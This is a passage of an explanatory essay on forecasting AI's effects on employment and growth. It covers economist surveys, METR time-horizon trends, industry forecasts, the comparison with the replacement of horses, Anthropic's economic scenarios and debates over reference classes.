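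Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the more recent example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. Yet in 2025 training programmes offered a record number of places, about 1,200, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors. Hinton said that year that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

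The forecast failed for several reasons. Most of the products looked for one condition, such as a stroke or a broken bone, and many did worse on scans from hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Radiologists also do much more than read scans, including advising other doctors and performing procedures. Someone has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis, and the number of scans keeps growing. The shortage of radiologists shows that narrow tools had little effect on employment in a licensed profession. It is weaker evidence about an AI system that could read any scan and write the report, and weaker still about office work that needs no licence.

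### The March 2026 survey

Economists often reason from past technologies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published in March as a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports forecasts of the US economy collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The forecasts came from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts invited, only 147 finished, and 121 of those met the criteria. Sixty-seven of the economists came from groups that study AI or growth, and the other two came from a group of famous economists.

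Respondents first judged which of three descriptions would best match AI's abilities in 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people.

| Scenario | Knowledge work | Physical work | Average probability from economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance software jobs that take an expert a day; writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
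| Moderate | Does almost all freelance software jobs that take an expert five days | Washes dishes as fast as people; drives taxis anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers; does years of research in months or days | Helps in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but they still expected the economy to grow by only 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, close to the 2.4 percent of the previous five years. That is higher than most official and private forecasts, which cluster around 2 percent, but growth at that rate would not transform the economy. They also forecast 2.5 percent for the late 2040s.

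Forecasts that assumed rapid progress were higher but still modest. The table gives each group's median forecast, except in the first row, which gives the average.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth to 2030, all scenarios considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
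| Growth in the late 2040s if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work in 2050 if rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

That share is now about 62 percent, and economists expected an ageing population to lower it even without AI. They expected it to fall by 7 percentage points if AI progress was rapid and by 2.8 points if it was slow. The 4.2-point difference, applied to about 270 million adults, is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues rounded down to about 10 million jobs lost to rapid progress. They warn that worlds with rapid and slow progress would differ in other ways too.

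The expected changes to knowledge work are small given the capabilities described in the rapid AI scenario. Economists expected white-collar jobs to stay at about a fifth of the labour force even under rapid progress, while superforecasters expected 16 percent by 2050. Economists expected clerical jobs to shrink, but their ranking of occupations was unrelated to AI exposure scores. They also expected workers to use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours in 2030, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks.

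### The history behind the forecasts

The reason economists gave most often for expecting such capable AI to change so little was slow and uneven adoption. They cited electrification, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise measured productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and one wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first."

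Some economists' explanations of their productivity forecasts resemble David's account of factories. One argued that firms adopting AI first spend heavily on retraining and new procedures, which national accounts do not count as investment. Productivity would therefore look low at first and rise later. Another expected a repeat of the late 1990s, when computers raised productivity growth for a few years before it fell back.

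Some respondents argued from the record of the whole economy. They pointed out that no developed country has sustained growth above 10 percent a year. Superforecasters relied on past growth more than on any other reason. A shorter account of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, puts the rapid forecasts in a similar context:

- The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001.
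- The share of adults in the labour force was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.
- The richest tenth of households last held 80 percent of the country's wealth, which economists expect by 2050 under rapid progress, in 1939.

These comparisons show that the forecasts stay within the range of the past century, but the future may not, because no earlier period had machines that could do most cognitive work. The survey displayed past data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on those data. Respondents who expected the fastest growth mostly reasoned from what AI might do, especially in science.

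### What the experts disagreed about

People who expect AI to transform the economy often say that economists underestimate how good AI will become. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI's economic effects is mainly about the technology. Karger and colleagues tested this claim by splitting the variation in forecasts into parts.

They imagined drawing one forecast at random by picking a scenario, then an economist, then an outcome from the range that economist considered possible. The result can vary because each economist is unsure or because economists disagree. Either kind of variation can concern which scenario will happen or what the economy will do within it. For growth up to 2030, the shares of the total variation were as follows.

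| Source of variation | Economists unsure themselves | Economists differing from each other |
|---|---|---|
| What the economy does within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Their disagreements with each other are almost entirely about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. AI experts showed the same pattern.

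The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7 and 20 percent. Economists expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point compared with the other scenarios, so this 13-point gap changes an overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. They disagreed much more about growth within a scenario. Under rapid progress, the middle half of growth forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

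If economists thought rapid AI would bring 20 percent growth, the same 13-point gap would change their overall forecasts by more than two points, and the likelihood of rapid progress would become a major source of disagreement. The test shows what these respondents disagreed about, but few of them expected explosive growth, so it is weaker evidence about disputes between economists and the most optimistic people at AI companies.

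Each scenario also combined office work with robotics, although the two may advance at very different speeds. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The programming projects of 2026 suggest that they were right about software. A respondent who chose "moderate" because robots would be slow may therefore have expected much the same office automation as one who chose "rapid".

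Another panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but expected growth of 3.0 percent up to 2030 if it happened, compared with 3.3 percent. The higher probability may reflect who took part as well as the later date. Under rapid progress, the new panel's 51 computer scientists expected 5 percent growth and only half of adults working or looking for work by 2050.

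## Extrapolating AI's own trend instead of past technologies

The economists in the March 2026 survey compared AI with electricity and computers. Other forecasters think no past tool is a useful comparison, because none improved at so many kinds of office work within a few years. Some extrapolate from AI's own record, while others compare AI with a new kind of worker that replaces an old one, as motor vehicles replaced horses.

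### How the trend argument works

People most often extrapolate data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation in four steps.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed.
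2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The chance falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

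The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. Agents also don't have a 50% chance of success on every task near their horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

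In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so it added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

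If that pace holds, the horizon after *m* more months will be 27 × 2^(*m*/3.6) hours. It would double about 3.3 times a year, growing roughly tenfold.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | about 270 hours, or nearly 7 working weeks | about 90 hours, or just over 2 weeks |
| November 2028 | about 2,700 hours, or well over a working year | about 290 hours, or 7 weeks |

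People who find this persuasive point out that few office projects would take one person more than a few months. If the faster trend holds, within two years AI could succeed at least half the time on most of these projects.

Extrapolating the trend has worked well so far, though the record is short, and the main error was underestimating the pace. A forecaster in March 2025 who started from one hour and assumed a doubling every seven months would have expected about 7 hours in November 2026. The measured figure was nearly four times that, though on a different set of tasks.

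Errors in measuring the horizon have a fairly small effect on forecasts that extrapolate its trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts the date at which AI reaches any given length by just over four months.

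However, multiplying the length of tasks AI can complete by the same factor is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's best models are well past 30 minutes, so the finding casts more doubt on the long-run trend than on the recent one.

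### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, once relied on time horizons to forecast when AI would replace programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in August that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

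On 10 November the group sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's previous forecast was the earliest in the group, and it gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

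A METR report on Anthropic changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts more than anything else. METR had access to the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI's help was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

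They then extended several trends to the superhuman researcher.

| What they extended | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much more they get done with AI, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

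The dates agree fairly well, but much of the evidence comes from one company over a short period. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

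The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace described in the original AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent.

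The biggest disagreement is about whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is less sure about what follows. Extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, which rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any such gain. The shortage could still slow progress later, when AI researchers have more ideas than they have the chips to test.

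### Exponential trends that bent

Extending a trend still involves choosing a reference class. A forecaster who expects horizons to keep doubling is assuming that exponential trends usually continue, but their record is mixed.

Some exponential trends in computer chips have lasted much longer than others. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, also grew exponentially, from 5 megahertz in Intel's 8086 in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in its Pentium 4 in 2004. At that rate, chips would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 gigahertz because faster ones produced too much heat. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960 for a different reason. Engineers later built a supersonic one, but it cost too much to run.

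METR fits an exponential to its data and rejects an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no evidence of slowing. This is a fair reason to describe past progress as exponential, but it is little evidence of when the trend will slow, because the lower half of an S-curve looks exponential too. METR notes that small differences in such data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Someone fitting a curve to processor clock speeds in 2003, shortly before they levelled off, would have had the same problem.

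A forecaster can do better by asking what drives the trend. In early 2026, the post *metr time horizons now 10x year* attributed the recent speed to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. If AI now does much of the research, the limit set by computing budgets may also matter less than the post assumed.

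### Long tasks and ordinary work

Even if the trend holds, it only measures capability. In *Against the METR graph*, Transformer describes how people share the chart with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR gives three reasons why a horizon as long as a working day would not allow AI to automate all jobs:

- Its tasks come with all the necessary information, so the human times are those of a newcomer. An employee who knows the project could do more in the same time.
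- Most tasks involve software, and horizons in other fields may differ by several orders of magnitude.
- The tasks have clear answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the original study's method to other kinds of work. Horizons had grown exponentially there too, but those for tasks that require using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both keep growing at the current pace, screen work will trail programming by about 19 to 24 months, but the lag will grow if progress on screen work slows.

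Progress may be slower on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, which is common in programming but rare in fields such as management. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's everyday work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led its own index of AI capabilities.

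The most direct challenge to the trend comes from records of work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons implied by these records with those estimated from general benchmark scores, where a horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The benchmark estimate for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while Google's own work implied about 9 minutes and OpenAI's about 12, and the gap was widening. When Naam compared the same models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

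Such figures are hard to interpret because real requests differ from exam questions. Naam answers the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of requests are too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80 percent success at any task length. Still, an employer cares about success on the requests that staff actually make, and a forecast of automation should start from those.

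An AI agent with a long time horizon can still save little labour if checking its work is slow. Suppose an agent attempts a 27-hour task and succeeds half the time, and an employee redoes the failures. If checking takes 3 hours, the average human time is 3 + 13.5 = 16.5 hours, a saving of 39 percent. If checking takes 14 hours, the firm saves nothing. Tasks where errors are serious need more checking and far greater reliability, as with self-driving cars.

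Adoption also takes investment. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said at Harvard in September 2026 that the range of tasks AI can do alone doubles every four to seven months. But he said that large firms gain little until they pay to reorganise their data and give the models the background information they need, according to Zhao's (2026) account of the talk for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Someone who accepts the METR trend can therefore still expect AI to spread slowly, as history suggests.

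### What Amodei and Altman have forecast

Some heads of AI companies predict job losses directly from AI's capabilities. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. That period runs until May 2030, so the forecast has not failed yet. Even then it would be hard to prove wrong, because Amodei said "could".

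In January 2026 Amodei repeated the warning in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and argued that earlier technologies were a poor guide. He said AI is improving faster than they did, and covers so much mental work that displaced workers may find it can also do the obvious alternative jobs. He added that when people find something AI does badly, the next model often does it well. He described AI as a general substitute for human labour rather than a substitute for particular jobs.

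Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also expects large job losses but draws on the older precedents. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear but people would find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. In February 2026, he said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though AI was also displacing some workers. Amodei and Altman agree about much of the technology, so they differ mainly over whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

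### Horses and people

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that the role of human labour might shrink and then vanish, as that of farm horses did when tractors arrived. Horses are an uncomfortable precedent because new technology had long increased demand for them. Between 1840 and 1900, as railways spread across the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold to more than 21 million, because goods still had to be hauled to and from stations. A forecaster in 1900 who used those sixty years of new machines as the reference class would have expected more horses, but by 1960 about 3 million remained.

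The railway took over one of the horse's tasks and raised demand for the others, while the motor vehicle could do nearly all of them. People who make the replacement argument think that spreadsheets and fourth-generation languages affected office workers as the railway affected horses, and that AI will be like the motor vehicle.

The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that horses could have kept working at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Human wages could also fall below the cost of living. If an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $2 of computing power, no employer has to pay a bookkeeper more than $2 for that hour. Whether the bookkeeper can earn more elsewhere depends on how much other work AI can do.

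The replacement argument also counters the usual claim that rising demand will keep people employed. In earlier cases, cheaper production brought new customers and new tasks, and people did the extra work because the machine could not. AI may be able to do the new tasks as well. Suppose software becomes so cheap that customers buy three times as much, but AI does nine-tenths of the work. People would then do 30 percent as much work as before.

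Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as tasks of varying complexity that machines gradually take over. In their model, as summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.

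*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) has a similar threshold. As long as some human thinking remains essential, its scarcity limits AI's effect on workers' share of income. Once none is essential, that share falls towards zero. Neither model predicts when AI will reach the threshold, which is what forecasters dispute.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee gave the main reply to the comparison with horses in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015, arguing that people, unlike horses, own assets, vote and often want other people to do things for them.

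Owning assets would let people share in the profits of AI even if their wages fell. But ownership is very unequal, and a bookkeeper with no savings would gain little from rising share prices. *Redistributive Policies* considers a future in which, without new policies, AI systems themselves capture a growing part of the economy.

Voting is a stronger protection. Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can vote for taxes on capital, licensing rules or limits on AI. This makes the outcome harder to forecast, because it depends on what governments do.

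The preference for people protects some work well. Parents may want a human teacher for their children even if an AI system explains fractions better. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, asks which roles could remain for labour once AI can do everything people can. But customers don't see most knowledge work, and few people care who reconciled an invoice. The reply therefore gives good reasons to think that people will not be displaced as horses were, but much weaker ones to think that office jobs will survive.

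### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) quantifies these ideas for the United States. Its model starts from an assumed share of work that AI takes over by 2030. Automation raises productivity and displaces workers, who then have to look for jobs in other occupations. From this the model calculates growth, unemployment and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

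The table combines their results with figures from Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI does | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% larger | 8.3% larger | 32% larger |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| White-collar employment | Little effect | Down about 4% | Down more than 20% |
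| Closest precedent | The internet | The internet and electricity at once | None |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year by 2030, whereas economists in the March survey expected about 3.3 percent growth under rapid progress. In the same scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026). That leaves more than 7 percent of workers unemployed because of AI, on top of ordinary unemployment of about 4 percent.

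The labour share falls in every scenario, and in the extreme one it falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers in that scenario receive 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would have been without AI. That equals 59.4 percent of the no-AI economy, compared with the 60 percent they would have received anyway. As a group they therefore earn almost the same, and owners of capital receive the whole gain. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* argues more generally that wages could rise or fall under full automation, because both output and capital's share of it rise steeply.

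Across the scenarios, GDP rises more than in proportion to the share of tasks. Each percentage point of tasks adds 0.4 percent to GDP in the modest scenario, 0.7 percent in the substantial one, and about 1 percent in the extreme one. The scenarios therefore differ not only in how widely firms use AI, but also in how capable it is, whether it assists workers or replaces them, and how easily displaced workers find other work. Each of these assumptions could be wrong independently of the others.

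The model excludes recessions and financial turmoil, including the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs. It also excludes robots that could do physical jobs. Including either would probably increase the job losses. The model also omits opposition to data centres and a possible pause in AI development, either of which would reduce job losses.

Anthropic sells AI, and it sold shares to the public that autumn. Its customers and investors have more reason to spend if they expect AI to do a third of the economy's work. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's, and an interactive version lets readers enter their own assumptions. Those assumptions matter more than who published the paper, because the model calculates what would follow from a given share of tasks but does not estimate which scenario is likely. Forecasters still have to get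 that share from AI's trend, the history of other technologies, or their own judgment.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose views varied widely, though the median answers matched the substantial scenario. Korinek, who now works at Anthropic, expects the next year or two to show how quickly capabilities improve and spread. Other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and the scenarios diverge sharply only towards 2030.

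## How forecasters choose a class and defend it

Forecasters who disagree about AI and jobs often end up disagreeing about method. One says past technologies spread slowly, another says no past technology was like AI, and each thinks the other is reasoning badly. AI forecasters have had this argument for more than twenty years.

In October 2005 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated on a mailing list whether anyone could take an outside view of when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought no past situation was similar enough. He said Kahneman's curriculum team had an obvious class because other teams had done much the same thing. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested using all the times someone predicted an event that they said was unlike any before it. A researcher could count how often such events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky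 answered that people with a conclusion already in mind will choose a class that supports it, and asked why the class shouldn't be predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

The best evidence for the outside view comes from small, repeated tasks. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, and on average finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. *Inside/Outside View*, on the discussion site LessWrong, describes this experiment and one on Christmas shopping. People who first planned where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a comparison group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about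 three days before, so detailed planning had made the forecasts worse.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accepted these results but compared them to drawing balls from one barrel, because a student's next essay is much like the last ten and the same habits delay each one. He did not think the results justified using the invention of farming to forecast AI, or telling people to ignore other arguments once they had chosen a reference class.

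### "Taboo Outside View"

In June 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the "AI 2027" scenario, published the essay "Taboo 'Outside View'". He had once urged people to use the outside view much more, but by then he thought the term covered so many practices that it did more harm than good. He guessed that only about a fifth of its uses involved a reference class. The table gives his main examples of these practices, some under plainer names, with a version of each from the debate about office work.

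| Practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Of 36 occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high-risk, 21 shrank between 2019 and 2024 |
| Analogy | Cash machines did not eliminate tellers, so AI will not eliminate accountants |
| Trend extrapolation | Time horizons double every 3.6 months and will keep doubling |
| Deference | Most economists expect modest growth, so modest growth is likely |
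| Bias correction | People who work on AI expect it too soon, so add five years to their dates |
| Distrust of strange conclusions | Mass unemployment caused by software sounds like science fiction |
| Intuition | It just feels like a decade |

Kokotajlo thought each of these methods was sometimes useful. He complained that experiments on reference classes had given the outside view a good reputation, and that people then used that reputation to justify the other methods. Someone who adds five years to a forecast to correct for bias usually picks the number by intuition and ignores any biases in the other direction. He proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name the method they were using.

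Yudkowsky predicted in the comments that this would not work, because people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". He thought they wanted the freedom to pick a class that gave the answer they wanted and then claim the authority of research on good forecasters. To stop this, he proposed a rule that the method counts as analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. Kokotajlo still preferred the more specific term, because it prompts the listener to ask which class the speaker means and why it is the best one.

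Other readers defended the old term. One suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is nearly always more than one. Another said that outside views had often improved his predictions, and that the slogan tended to make conversations worse. A third questioned Yudkowsky's rule, arguing that even treating this year as similar to the last ten is a judgment, so a forecast of AI differs from a forecast of essay deadlines only in degree. That seems right, but the difference is very large, because someone can check the essay forecast within a month and repeat it hundreds of times.

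### Reference class tennis

Reference class tennis, a name Yudkowsky coined, starts when two people each think a different class is obvious and neither has a rule for choosing between them that the other must accept. His example was the idea that AI could improve itself and quickly transform the world.

- A LessWrong user put this among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero.
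- Hanson put it among the rare times when growth sped up, such as the arrival of farming and industry. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years and the industrial economy about every 15, and by extending the pattern he expected the next economy to double every week or two.
- Yudkowsky's own class, if he had to play, contained the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, and its lesson was that people who expect more of the same end up looking far too cautious.

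All three describe the same event, and whatever happens, one of them will look obvious afterwards. Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the number of possible classes is unlimited "and everyone has a different one". Hanson also thought Yudkowsky had been unfair, since Hanson had discussed many other arguments and never claimed that his growth figures settled the matter.

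The dispute over reference classes continued in 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) said the question was whether AI is normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, disputes their comparisons with electricity and the personal computer. It instead compares AI with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread over years rather than decades, then argues that AI may belong in a new category. Yet it also draws on the history of chess, where a person working with a computer was stronger than the computer alone only until about 2013.

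The same essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Much of its disagreement with them is about AI's effects over a longer period, so someone forecasting office jobs over the next ten years could accept most of both essays.

In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), the superforecaster David Manheim explains why no neutral rule settles which reference class is right. He asked how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, then 37, would live. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small countries would be a better class. The best might be dictators with nuclear weapons who had seen Libya's Muammar Gaddafi give up his nuclear programme and later die in an uprising, but that class has only one member.

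Manheim argues that every reference class depends on a model of what causes the outcome. A demographer thinks of age and a political scientist thinks of coups, so they start from different cases. He advised consulting several models. For AI, he expected a dozen researchers to produce at least a dozen classes.

### Four defences of one claim

Forecasters usually defend a class by appealing to surface similarity, a shared mechanism, the number of cases or a track record. Each defense can be tried on a claim programmers often hear, that AI is just another programmer-replacement scare. People who say this are usually thinking of COBOL, fourth-generation languages, The Last One and offshoring, and conclude that AI will not cut the number of programmers either.

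Surface similarity is the easiest kind to establish. For example, vendors again promise that ordinary people will make their own software, and journalists again announce the end of a profession. Hanson favours surface features because people already know they are useful, and because reasoning from them takes fewer steps that could go wrong. But these are features of the predictions, and they reveal little about the tools. A machine that takes over a job's central task also resembles the dial telephone and the mechanised loom. Autor and Thompson's two clerical occupations looked alike 40 years ago and then diverged, so even a close match can mislead.

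Forecasters have a harder time showing that the past and present cases share a mechanism. Programmers kept their jobs through earlier scares partly because the tools sped up only coding, a minor part of most projects, and partly because people wanted more software. AI agents also test and debug, as in the rewrite of Bun, so much of the first protection has gone. The second may remain, but that depends on how much demand for software grows as it gets cheaper, which nobody has measured well. The claim of a shared mechanism is therefore half right at best. Forecasters who use this defence also lose some of the outside view's simplicity, because they are now arguing about causes.

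The number of cases adds less support to the claim if the cases aren't independent. Suppose the list has six scares, none of which ended in a sharp fall. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. It gives a 1 in 8 chance that the next scare will end in a sharp fall. But all six cases involve one occupation in one long computing boom, and strong demand could have prevented a sharp fall every time. If they amount to a single independent case, the same rule gives 1 in 3. Manheim's *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) raises this problem for technological revolutions, which are so few and so different from one another that a forecaster's view of what has changed can easily overwhelm the base rate.

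The claim is weaker by Yudkowsky's rule. The Last One and most fourth-generation languages resemble one another much more than they resemble an agent that can port half a million lines of code, so he would call the comparison an analogy.

A class's track record is how well earlier forecasts from it have done. Someone who dismissed the warnings of 1981, 1987 and 1991 would have been right each time about the total number of people who write software, which counts in the claim's favour. But they would have been wrong about the narrower occupation of computer programmer after 2000, when the number working full time fell by 30 percent in seven years. Researchers have separately measured how well forecasts by analogy have done across many technologies. Another problem with this claim's record is how its supporters chose the cases.

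### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases by how they turned out and then using them to estimate how often things turn out that way. A list of failed predictions has a failure rate of 100 percent because whoever compiled it left out the successful ones. Such a list can show that people often predict the end of a job too early, but it gives no base rate, because some jobs did disappear and the list omits them.

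James Martin was right about telephone operators but wrong about the programmers he compared them with. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half of the country's network, so that callers could dial their own calls. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the change in each city, then compared cities before and after it. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

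Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to link the census records of women who lost these jobs, since many had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it. Many became secretaries, typists or food service workers.

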